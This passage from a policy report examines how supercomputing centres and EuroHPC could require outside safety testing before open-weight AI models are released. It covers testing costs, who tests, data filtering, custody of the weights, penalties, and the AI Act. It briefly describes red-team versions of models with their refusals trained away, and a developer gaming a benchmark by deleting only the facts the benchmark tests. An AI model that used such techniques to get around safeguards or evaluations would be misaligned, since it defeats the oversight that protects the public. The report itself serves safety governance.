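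Retraining on the scale that Wallace and colleagues assumed would cost much more. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys between 330,000 and 500,000 hours. On GH200 processors, that provides at least 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than was used to train BLOOM. No university would spend more on attacking a model than on building it. For Apertus, the same budget would add 6 to 8 per cent to the cost of training, which is a lot for a project on a tight schedule. A sensible rule would require every team to supply a version with its refusals trained away, and would require heavy retraining only for models that come close to failing the tests without it.

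The skilled people needed for testing are harder to find than GPU-hours. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, specialists wrote more than 100 laboratory protocols from their own experience, with errors for the model to diagnose. The team kept the best 52 and had 12 PhD biologists take the test for comparison. A supercomputing centre could not build such a test by itself, but it could use one built by others. Uplift trials are even more demanding. CSIS describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. A government might fund such a trial once a year, but is unlikely to fund one for every academic release.

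The tester also has to keep at least some of its questions secret, because a test loses its value when everyone can read it. Wallace and colleagues trained their attack version on the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Swiss AI listed for Apertus 1.5. A team that wanted a low score could instead delete from its model only the facts that the public questions cover.

The condition also needs a deadline, because otherwise a busy tester could block a release for months. But if models went out automatically when the deadline passed, any that the tester was too busy to check would be released untested. The centre could instead give the tester six weeks, for example, and then pass the work to the next tester on a list.

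### Choosing the assessor

A university team could do the screening test on its own model, but somebody else should do the full test. Developers know their model best and already have the weights, and much of the published evidence comes from them. But they also want to release the model, often by a date they have promised to partners. OpenAI published its methods in enough detail for outsiders to find weaknesses. Moonshot published less, and Maier points out that outsiders cannot check its comparison with closed models on a private benchmark.

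The host could run the tests on its own machine, so the weights would not have to leave the building. But it would rarely have staff who can judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous, and CSCS and RIKEN would be testing models they helped build. A host is better suited to providing an isolated set of processors and checking that the tester has received the right files.

A government institute has the expertise to test models, and in Britain it also has the computing time. The UK government lets AISI decide how to use its guaranteed share of the AIRR, so AISI could test a British academic model on the machine where the team trained it. But AISI has no duty to do so, and when the government set up AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator.

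AISI's recent work suggests that it would not test a large academic model unless asked. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its study of open-weight models because they were candidates for the strongest open hacking model at the time. It found that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A model like Apertus is too far behind to affect that measurement. If the government wanted AISI to test academic models, it would have to give AISI that job and probably more staff. The government would then be funding the computer, employing the tester and hoping for a successful British model, so AISI would need to be free to publish unwelcome results.

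Other countries have less to build on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the institutes' priorities differ widely, and that Singapore's seems to focus more on particular applications than on frontier risks. They suggest that the EU's AI Office could extend its new network of model evaluators to open-weight releases. That would suit EuroHPC, whose machines are in many countries.

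Contractors could fill some of the gap. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was much more reliable over long hacking sessions than the open models it had tested before. SecureBio did comparable work on biology for OpenAI. But a contractor that depends on developers for its next job has a reason to be lenient. The centre should therefore choose and pay the contractor, perhaps by setting aside a small share of the budget for large allocations.

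For most models, testing by a contractor the centre chooses would be enough. A government institute would take over if the screening results came close to the limit or the tests required secret information. The institute would then examine a few models a year, which is more realistic than asking it to examine every one.

### From test result to decision

If the model passes, the team publishes the scores and then the weights. But the tester first needs a standard to judge it by.

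The standard could be absolute, like OpenAI's "High" level, or relative to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues put extra emphasis on the relative comparison because a developer can do little after releasing the weights. Moonshot used a looser comparison, arguing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a weak argument for release, because companies can ban users and block requests on their closed models, but nobody can do that for downloaded weights.

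If the comparison is with other open models, nearly every general-purpose academic model will pass immediately. That may well be the right result, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the one before, could take open models to a dangerous level. A centre could use the comparison for most decisions and add an absolute limit above which any model goes to the government institute, whatever else is available. Specialised biological models would need the absolute limit anyway, because they often have no close equivalent to download.

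A model that fails might still be suitable for release after changes. More refusal training won't help much, since anyone with the weights can undo it. Developers can also try "unlearning", which aims to erase selected knowledge from a finished model, but Özcan and colleagues describe it as an early-stage technique that may not survive retraining. It would be safer to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later stages without the material that caused the problem. This only works if the dangerous ability appeared late and the team still has the checkpoint and enough GPU-hours.

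The team could also restrict access. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers let only vetted researchers download the riskiest useful models, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data, though one careless recipient could leak the weights to everyone. They also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without receiving its weights. A supercomputing centre could run one fairly easily, since it already checks users' identities and gives them accounts on a shared machine. But somebody would have to pay for the processors and staff long after the original allocation ended, and the centre would have to stop users from copying the weights out.

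If none of this is enough, the team doesn't release the weights. The condition should then state where the team must keep its copies and who may access them. Otherwise a dangerous model could end up on a departmental server that a dozen people can log in to.

### Changing the data before training

By the final test, a team has used most of its GPU-hours. If the model learned something dangerous during the main run, the team can't reliably remove it and probably doesn't have enough GPU-hours left to start again. A team that accepts the testing condition before training has more choices. It can filter hazardous material out of the training data, try the filter on a small model first, and save checkpoints before the stages most likely to cause problems. It can also warn its partners that the open release depends on the test.

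Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro provides a rare measurement of the effect of filtering training data. The company removed security-related material from reinforcement learning and from an earlier stage called mid-training, but kept its general coding tasks. Given three attempts at each exploit task, the filtered model solved 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the unfiltered version, so its failure rate doubled. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival, scored slightly higher than the filtered model, at 85.7 per cent.

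The filter had a modest effect. K3.1 Pro still solved four-fifths of these tasks and did far better than K3, so it remains a very capable hacking tool. Moonshot may have filtered too late, since K3.1 Pro started from a model that had already completed its main training. But earlier filtering might not have helped much more, because finding and exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as ordinary programming.

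Filtering may work better in biology, where the most dangerous knowledge is rarer and further from everyday tasks, but the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, and found no substantial difference in biology. However, halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts in place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Those models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

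A fully open project like Apertus is committed to publishing its training data and the code that prepared it. But if the team also published a list of the documents its filter had removed, attackers could use it to find those documents and retrain the model on them. The testing condition should let the team keep that list private.

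## Whether a centre could stop a release

A team could accept a testing condition, fail the test and upload its model anyway. The centre can physically prevent this only while every copy of the weights is on its own machine. Once a copy leaves, the centre must rely on the team's promises and any penalties it can impose.

### Where the weights are

Training software regularly saves checkpoints so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues saved one every 250 steps. At full scale, each step covered 16.8 million tokens, and each of the 4,096 processors got through 723 tokens a second:

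250 × 16,800,000 ÷ (4,096 × 723) ≈ 1,400 seconds

A new copy of the model appeared about every 24 minutes. The first copies would have been useless, but later ones were probably usable long before the run ended.

These files are on the host's disks, but the team controls them. CSCS's rules let a project's principal investigators on Alps read, change or delete anything in the project's directory. LUMI gives every project member access to the project's shared files by default (LUMI, 2026).

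Copying a model's files to another machine doesn't take long. BigScience put BLOOM's weights at 329 gigabytes, which would take about 45 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A full checkpoint, which also held the data needed to resume training, was 2.3 terabytes and would take about five hours. Anyone with a full checkpoint and enough processors can finish the training run elsewhere.

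Hosts even encourage teams to make copies. LUMI doesn't back up users' data and tells users to keep their own backups, and Bristol has the same policy for Isambard-AI. A host that wanted to stop the weights from leaving its system would have to store a second copy itself, but this would take little disk space. BigScience published a checkpoint for every 5,000 of BLOOM's roughly 95,000 training steps. Nineteen full checkpoints, one for each of those intervals, would fill 44 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the main disk system at Alps.

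While BigScience was training BLOOM, it copied the training logs to the Hugging Face website every hour, according to its *Research workshop on large language models*. Its project page also directed readers there for intermediate checkpoints during training. Some of these may not yet have been public, because Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) presented the checkpoints as part of the release on 12 July. Training ended on 6 July, so a tester who waited for the finished model would have had six days to test it before release.

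The first Apertus model's intermediate checkpoints are in the same public repository as its final weights, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*. For version 1.5, Swiss AI released the final weights first and promised the intermediate checkpoints in the following weeks. That order suits a testing condition better, because the team publishes nothing before the final test.

People who download Apertus 1.5 must give a username and email address and accept conditions. Swiss AI advises them to fetch new weights every six months, partly so that requests to delete personal data take effect, but can't make them.

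### What the terms let a host do

CSC can suspend or close a LUMI account without notice if it has a justified reason to suspect a breach of the terms. But releasing an untested model isn't a breach. The closest rule in LUMI's terms bans distributing "malicious content", which a court would probably take to mean malware because the phrase appears in the same line as spam and harassment. Even a justified suspension only blocks the team's access to the copy on LUMI.

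CSC may also access users' files to keep the service available, secure and of good quality, for example by taking backups, moving files, reproducing faults or detecting intruders. This is hard to read as permission to give the weights to an outside tester, especially as CSC promises to keep users' files confidential. The wording at UPPMAX, Uppsala University's computing centre, is more useful because it lets the centre monitor how people use its machines to verify that they follow its rules. If UPPMAX made testing a rule, it could check whether users complied.

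LUMI's terms don't transfer ownership of users' files to CSC. After an account closes, the user has 90 days to ask for a copy, and CSC will make a reasonable effort to provide one. The terms state no exception for users who broke the rules. CSC would have a stronger case for withholding files if it only suspended the account, because the promise to return them applies after cancellation or termination. Suspension might work for a few weeks while a tester finishes, but using it to keep a team's model indefinitely would look like bad faith.

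The University of Bristol has more powers it could use. Its access terms let it close accounts if someone's use of Isambard-AI poses a security risk to "any third party", which might cover training a model that helps people break into hospital networks. It can also halt or slow data transfers when necessary to protect its legitimate interests. If a project has gone through a due diligence assessment, users may exchange data only with the places listed in that assessment, which Bristol or UKRI must have approved.

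The rule on approved places is the most promising. Bristol could approve the team's own university as a destination and leave out Hugging Face until the tester has reported. But the rule may not cover what the team does with a copy once it reaches the university. Halting transfers is harder, because Bristol would have to spot the right one. The larger Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which wouldn't stand out on a machine where users move terabytes. *Acceptable Use*, the policy of Bristol's supercomputing centre, BriCS, also lets staff order users to stop an activity, but only if it harms the running of the facilities.

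Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's Schedule 1, intellectual property belongs to whoever generates it, unless the parties agree otherwise. A centre does not need to own a model's weights to restrict their release, because a team can promise not to publish weights it owns. Ownership would be more useful after a leak, since a copyright owner can ask a website to take down a file, though it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. A centre with no rights in the weights would have to ask the team to make the request.

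A host that wanted to hold back weights would therefore need a new clause. The team would have to promise to keep every checkpoint in approved places until the tester has reported, even if the allocation ends first. The host would need the right to block transfers, give the tester access in confidence, and delay returning files until the result is settled. It should also be able to lock its own copy. CEDIA's *Terms and conditions*, from Ecuador's research network, already allow the network to lock content that breaks the rules of its computing cluster. But locking a copy wouldn't stop a release if the team had a backup elsewhere, so the promise about approved places matters most.

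### Penalties and when they hurt

The table ranks the penalties open to a host, starting with the most useful.

| Penalty | During training | With a finished, unreleased model | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing future allocations | Strong if the team plans another model | Just as strong | Still hurts, but too late to stop the release |
| Withholding remaining hours | Very strong at first, then weaker | Almost none | None |
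| Telling the home university or funder | Useful if the employer steps in | Strong if the employer orders a delay | Discipline or lost funding |
| Claiming damages | Little | Mainly a deterrent | Possible, but the host's loss is hard to prove |

Because the Apertus team plans further releases, losing access to Alps could end the project. CSCS already bars people from "all present and future use" of its facilities if they let someone else use their account. It could reasonably ban a team that knowingly released a dangerous model. A ban would have been a weaker threat to BigScience, whose 1,000 or more researchers came together for one project. Many of them probably didn't need Jean Zay for their other work.

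A host often can't refuse an allocation by itself. Williams (2025) reports in *The Isambards* that the University of Bristol has only 5 per cent of Isambard-AI's time. But a host can sometimes refuse to open an account for someone who has been given time. CSC, for example, reserves the right to reject any application for a LUMI account.

Withholding hours works best early in a training run, when more hours remain. A third of the way through the main Apertus run, CSCS could have withheld about 4 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $8 million to $12 million to replace at $2 to $3 an hour. With a week left of a 90-day run, replacing the remaining hours would have cost only about $1 million.

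A university that runs its own machine can go further. At IUSS, a university in Pavia, unauthorised use of the data centre leads to immediate loss of access, possible disciplinary action and, in serious cases, liability for damage, according to IUSS (2025). A national centre would have to persuade the user's employer to act. This should be easier for Isambard-AI, because users accept its terms on behalf of their institution, so a user's breach is also the institution's. It would have been harder with BLOOM, whose collaborators all either volunteered or had an agreement with their employer, according to BigScience (2022). A volunteer's employer might not have considered the model its business.

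Some centres increase their penalties gradually. Under the National Supercomputing Centre's *Terms of Use of High-Performance Computing Facilities*, which apply in Slovakia, the first step is a notice to the project leader, and repeated or serious breaches can get computing jobs suspended. Gradual penalties are sensible for someone who overloads a shared machine, but a team can release a dangerous model only once, so a testing clause should allow the strongest penalty for a first breach.

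Suing for damages is the weakest option. LUMI's users are liable for damage and costs to LUMI even after their accounts close, and Bristol can sue for losses that include harm to its reputation. But if someone uses a released model to attack a water company, the water company bears most of the loss. Bristol's terms do make the user's institution cover third-party claims against Bristol over the institution's use of the machine.

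A contract could instead require a team that breaks the condition to repay the market value of its computing time. A university might take that seriously, but a doctoral student couldn't pay, and courts may refuse to enforce a disproportionate sum. A court order against publication would be more useful than money. English courts are often willing to enforce a clear promise not to do something, but the host would have to learn of the planned release before it happened.

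### Releasing computing time in stages

A host can keep some leverage by granting hours in instalments. CSCS assigns time in three-month windows under its general policies, and could make the next window depend on a test. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, once everything is set up, a team could train the larger Apertus model in about 90 days. A run that began at the start of a window could finish before the test was due. Teams also lose any hours they don't use in a window, so a tester's delays would reduce their computing time unless CSCS made an exception.

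Tying the test to training progress would be better. For example, the tester could take a copy when training is 70 per cent complete, and the host could withhold the last 20 per cent of the computing hours until the results arrive. In a 90-day run, the tester would have nine days before training had to stop. That is tight but possible, since the British and American institutes needed about a week for their preliminary hacking assessment of Kimi K3. Each further day of delay would leave 4,096 processors idle, wasting about 98,000 GPU-hours unless other users could take them.

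An unfinished model can look safer than the final one, which is the weakness of this design. Much of the improvement usually comes at the end of a run, when the team lowers the learning rate. A tester could partly correct for this by giving the copy a short extra run with a falling learning rate and teaching it to follow instructions. But the tester couldn't measure what later training would add, so the finished model would need its own test.

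The host could also make a separate grant of computing hours for later training, only after the base model passes the test. This puts the test closer to release, but leaves the host with less to withhold. At the speed of the first Apertus run, the 2 trillion extra tokens used for the larger Apertus 1.5 model would take about 750,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.5 million to $2.3 million. Teaching a model to chat usually takes far fewer GPU-hours, so a team with a copy of the base model could rent the processors elsewhere.

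For a team that applies repeatedly, the simplest design is to grant the next allocation only if the previous model was tested before its release. Apertus 1.5 continued the training of version 1.0, so CSCS could have required a report on 1.0 before granting time for 1.5, without leaving any hardware idle. A test during training would still be useful as a warning, while the team can change its plans.

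None of these designs stops a team willing to publish an unfinished model, so the host would still need the promise about approved places.

### When the host is also a developer

A centre that mainly supplies computing time may also help with training, as IDRIS experts did with BLOOM, according to GENCI. CSCS is much more closely involved with Apertus, and released version 1.5 jointly with ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal institutes of technology. CSCS could therefore refuse to take part in a release without having to show that anyone had broken its rules.

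CSCS could also put pressure on the team during training. Its engineers fixed faults in the system software, kept spare processors ready and raised the time limit on large jobs to 48 hours. If CSCS withdrew this special support, the run would become slower and less reliable, even if the team kept all its accounts.

But CSCS had little formal say over the model itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list all 15 CSCS co-authors under infrastructure and none under evaluations. Two of the three project leaders came from EPFL and the third from ETH Zurich. If those leaders had copies of the weights, they could probably publish them without CSCS, unless the partners had agreed otherwise.

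ETH Zurich has more power than CSCS alone, because it runs CSCS and employs one of the project's leaders. It could order both to wait without relying on the terms of an allocation. EPFL would have to agree separately. The three partners could agree in writing before training that none of them will publish the model until an outside tester has reported.

CSCS can also share a model without publishing its weights. It has launched an API service that gives its users, and through them the Swiss academic community, access to Apertus 1.5. If a later version failed its test, CSCS could keep the weights on its own machines and give approved researchers access through an API.

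## Legal power to set conditions, and Europe's contest for an open frontier model

A team is bound by a testing condition only if those with authority over the computing time have written it into the terms. For the largest models that Europe plans to train on public machines, that authority is held mainly by EuroHPC's Governing Board, where the European Commission votes on the Union's behalf alongside the participating countries. The board gained new powers in January 2026. A few weeks later, the Commission and EuroHPC opened a contest to train an open model with several times as many parameters as Apertus.

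### What EuroHPC's board can require

The Council of the European Union widened EuroHPC's mandate by adding Article 12b to its founding regulation. The article mainly concerns AI gigafactories, which are data centres big enough to train very large models and run them for many users.

Paragraph 11 of the article allows EuroHPC to give free computing time from the Union's share, on its existing AI factories as well as on gigafactories, to European projects that develop open frontier models. It must choose the projects through an open competition, and the winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe.

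A team that had to wait a few weeks for a tester could still meet that duty, because the paragraph sets no deadline for release. Withholding a model that failed its test would be harder to reconcile with the duty. The team could argue that an API, or downloads for vetted researchers, would make the model widely available without putting the weights online. But "open" usually implies published weights, and the regulation doesn't define the word. EuroHPC should settle this in its contest rules, before a team has a finished model and a legal duty to share it.

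For gigafactories, paragraph 14 lets the board set the conditions of the Union's access time. The board also makes specific rules for projects that are strategic for the Union and for projects related to security. The security rules concern how security-related projects get time, so the general power over conditions is more useful for requiring safety tests of other models. The article limits that power only on who gets access and who pays: the board must admit users from the EU and associated countries, charge nothing to public bodies and several other groups, and reserve some time for EU-funded research. A testing condition is compatible with these limits, although a public university that had to pay for its own tests might complain that its access was no longer free.

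The board has a similar power over EuroHPC's ordinary supercomputers. Article 16 of the 2021 regulation lets it set general access conditions, and different ones for particular types of users or applications. It could therefore start by setting conditions for large AI models on the machines it already has.

The Commission can't impose a testing rule alone. The Union holds half of the board's votes on gigafactory access, but a decision also needs the support of at least 55 per cent of participating member states, representing at least 65 per cent of those states' population. If all 27 EU countries take part, at least 15 must agree. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so they would need only one medium-sized ally to block a testing rule. The states also could not impose one against the Commission's wishes.

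### How far public terms reach into a gigafactory

The Union may pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more participating countries must contribute at least as much. A consortium, which usually includes private companies, covers the rest and the running costs. The Union and the countries get computing time in proportion to their contributions.

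| Share of the computing time | Who sets the terms | How a testing condition could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Union, up to 17% | EuroHPC's Governing Board | As a condition of access |
| Participating countries, at least as much as the Union | The countries that pay | Through national rules, or by passing the time to EuroHPC |
| Consortium, 66% if the Union and the countries pay 17% each | The consortium | Through its contract with EuroHPC |

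Even the Union's share would be large. The Commission has described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced processors. The Union's share would be equivalent to 17,000 of them, about four times as many as were used to train Apertus. If those 17,000 were no faster than the processors in Alps and ran at a third of their peak speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in three weeks. The consortium's 66,000 could do it in less than a week, and the board's access conditions would not apply to them.

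A country can voluntarily bring some of its national share of time under those conditions by giving it to EuroHPC. Under the regulation, that time becomes Union time, intended primarily for start-ups and smaller companies.

EuroHPC would have to use the Hosting Agreement, its contract with the organisation that represents the consortium, to set testing conditions on the consortium's computing time. This agreement must allow the Union "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the facility to protect its strategic interests and security. A model that helps people make weapons is a security matter, so EuroHPC would have grounds to ask for testing. The consortium would probably object that it had paid for most of the machine and that the regulation protects its operational autonomy.

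Each gigafactory must also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that fund it. The operator needs this body's approval for major changes in ownership, finances or strategic purpose, and before it gives organisations from outside the EU access that might raise security concerns. It doesn't need approval for the training of a dangerous model. A European company could therefore buy computing time, train such a model and publish it without a vote by the governance body, whereas an American company might have to accept testing as a condition of approval.

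The call for these facilities opened on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC will find it much easier to put testing into the Hosting Agreements before the consortia sign them than afterwards. A testing clause there would also have more force than most user terms, because the agreements must give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes.

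Once a gigafactory is running, its operator must send the board an audit report and data on the Union's computing time by 31 January each year. The operator could include testers' reports on large models, which would help the board see whether its condition was working. But some of the models could have been public for a year by then, and the reporting duty doesn't cover the consortium's own computing time.

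Public control of the equipment may also weaken as it ages. EuroHPC owns its part for at least five years, after which the Hosting Agreement can transfer that part to the consortium. In return, the Union would receive computing time equal to the equipment's remaining value, which would shrink as the processors became obsolete.

### The rules of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026, less than a month after the new regulation took effect. The contest offered one project up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, on one or more machines suited to AI (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). Applicants had to propose a general-purpose model "equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. EuroHPC contributes the computing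 time (EuroHPC JU, 2026), and AI-BOOST, an EU-funded programme of AI competitions, runs the contest. The arrangement closely matches the free access that Article 12b allows for open frontier models.

Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) summarises the rules more fully. Applicants had to be companies established in the EU and under EU control. They could bring academic partners, but a private company had to lead. They also needed experience of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all the official EU languages. The model had to have a modular design, such as a mixture of experts, and align fully with the EU's AI Act and the principles of open science, including open weights and architecture.

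The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* also lists a commitment to European values and to broad community access to the finished model.

None of these four announcements requires dangerous capability testing, names an outside tester or requires the winner to wait for a test result before publishing. The Guide for Applicants and the winner's access agreement could still add such terms. In the published summaries, the organisers address the developer's ownership more carefully than its model's potential capabilities.

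The contest is stricter about releasing the model than its predecessor, in which Tilde won time on LUMI. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, winners of the earlier contest had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and they could publish their findings instead of the weights. Summaries of the new contest mention no such alternative, although its model is supposed to compete with the best in the world.

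The organisers missed an opportunity to require an outside test. EuroHPC's usual calls cover many small projects, and a new question on the form would burden hundreds of teams that will never train anything dangerous. This contest had one winner, an unusually large award and an explicit aim of matching the frontier, so a testing requirement would have affected only the winner.

### EUROPA and its leader

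Applications closed on 13 April. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026), covers openness, languages and European autonomy but includes no plan for safety testing. Domyn (2026) also included no such plan in its statement that day, which described the award as one of the largest grants of AI computing the EU had ever made.

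Domyn, formerly called iGenius, could easily show experience with large models. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists the 355-billion-parameter Colosseum and the 263-billion-parameter Domyn-Large among Domyn's earlier work. Domyn's partners in EUROPA include two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation.

Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told Reuters on 25 June that the company would train the model from scratch, release it within a year, and make it fully open-source and reproducible (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*). If a test went badly, the consortium might therefore have to withhold the model's data and code as well as its weights.

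The latest public plans are from the end of October. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, gives an expected size of about 500 billion parameters and a release in 2027. That leaves time to arrange a test and probably to change the training data.

On 20 October, Domyn released Domyn Edge, a small model with 4 billion parameters that it trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. By the usual approximation, training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about four-fifths of what BLOOM used. A screening threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered the model, but a rule based on parameter count would have ranked it far below every other model in this account.

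A company, Domyn, leads EUROPA, so EUROPA's model, like Tilde's, isn't really academic, even with Fraunhofer involved. Domyn could afford to repay the value of its allocation as a penalty, but losing access to public machines would affect it less than a university, because it depends on them much less.

*Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Domyn has raised about $1.1 billion, largely to expand its own supercomputer in southern Italy. That machine, also called Colosseum, has nearly 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. If EuroHPC withheld computing time over a missing test, Domyn might finish training its model there, but it would lose the Commission's backing and have to take processors away from paying customers.

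Domyn, at least, has reasons not to publicly oppose a testing requirement. It sells to banks, governments and other buyers who care about control over their models. Its *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) describes meetings between Sharka and two members of the Commission, and presents European regulation as a competitive advantage.

### Why 400 billion parameters may mean less training than Apertus

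A model that meets the contest's size requirement could be far beyond anything a public centre has trained, depending on how many of its parameters it uses for each token. The table assumes 15 trillion training tokens for every design, the amount used for the first Apertus.

| Design | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 times |
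| Mixture of experts at the threshold | 111 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Equal |
| Larger Apertus model | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Mixture of experts, 400 billion or more in total | 30 billion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% |

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. The largest Llama 3.1 model, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took about the amount of compute shown in the first row. A mixture-of-experts model could meet the contest's minimum with less than half the compute used to train Apertus.

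The contest favours mixtures of experts, and recent ones use only a small share of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If EUROPA's model has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have to use more than a fifth of its parameters on each token to cross 10^25 FLOP. With 30 trillion tokens, 56 billion parameters per token would be enough.

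The size of the award points the same way. The announcements give it only as a percentage, but the four most powerful EuroHPC machines in early 2026 (JUPITER in Germany, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5) had a combined peak of about 3.7 × 10^19 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the consortium received its full 2.5 per cent for a year and achieved a third of peak speed, it would get:

0.025 × 3.7 × 10^19 × 31,500,000 × 0.33 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

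That figure is rough, and newer machines would raise it, but it is well short of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP needed for a dense 400-billion-parameter model, even before counting failed runs and experiments. Unless Domyn adds a lot of computing from Colosseum, it will most likely build a mixture-of-experts model that stays below 10^25 FLOP.

Staying below that level would greatly change what the law requires of EUROPA, but as Kimi K2 shows, it wouldn't make the model safe.

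### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but has to convince the Commission.

Article 55 requires such developers to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The Act's preamble calls for evaluations particularly before the model first reaches the market.

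A code of practice published in 2025 gives the details. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Domyn has signed the code.

For a model above the threshold, the contest's demand for alignment with the AI Act already covers much of what a testing condition would require. But the Act does not require the developer to get the AI Office's permission before publishing, and it leaves the developer in charge of most of the testing. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.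 Those powers would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold have far fewer obligations. They must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The code's documentation commitments exempt free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Open-source developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

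So if EUROPA's model takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, EUROPA could keep its promise to follow the AI Act without testing the model for biological or cyber risks. The Commission could close this gap by designating the model as posing a systemic risk, which the Act allows on the basis of criteria such as capabilities, reach and number of parameters. But it would be simpler for EuroHPC to write the Article 55 duties into EUROPA's access terms, however much compute the model ends up using.

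#### Research and open source

The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts most research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A genome model that stays inside a laboratory would usually qualify, but a general chatbot that anyone can download would not, even if a university built it, because its purpose is no longer only research.

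It is less clear whether a free university release counts as placing a model on the market, because the Act ties that term to commercial activity. But the term includes supply free of charge, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as an example, so a university would be unwise to assume that its free release doesn't count.

The guidelines also treat roughly 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a language model is general-purpose. BLOOM, TildeOpen, Apertus and Domyn Edge are above that figure, while Fugaku-LLM is below it. To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. A non-commercial licence, which the earlier contest accepted, doesn't qualify.

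The guidelines also leave a gap for teams that adapt someone else's model. Such a team generally takes on a developer's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2 that would be about 10^24 FLOP, more than double the total used to train BLOOM. A university group could therefore do extensive extra training on a strong open-weight model, on a public machine, without acquiring any duties under the Act. The lower threshold proposed earlier, 10^22 FLOP of new training, would apply to such a project at about a hundredth of the Kimi K2 figure.

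#### Whether the host has any duties

The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A centre that only rents out or grants processor time is not a provider, and the Act does not oblige it to check its users' models. The guidelines normally treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, which for EUROPA would be Domyn.

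A host that helps build and publish a model has more reason to worry. CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL, for example, would be sensible to agree which of them is responsible for Apertus 1.5. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have some effect even on an ordinary host, because the developer has to secure the physical infrastructure and can't do that without the host's cooperation while the weights are on the host's disks.

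The Act also does not prevent a host or allocator from asking for more than it requires. It is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, so a national ban on untested open models might not survive a legal challenge. A condition on free computing time is easier to defend, because a team that dislikes it can decline the offer.

The Commission is in an awkward position because it launched the contest, chose the winner, and casts half the votes on EuroHPC's board, and its AI Office would police the finished model. Even acting in good faith, officials who have presented EUROPA as proof that Europe can build frontier AI would find it hard to hold the model back. That is a good reason to have someone outside the Commission do the test, and to name the tester in the access terms.

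### Powers in the United States, Switzerland and Japan

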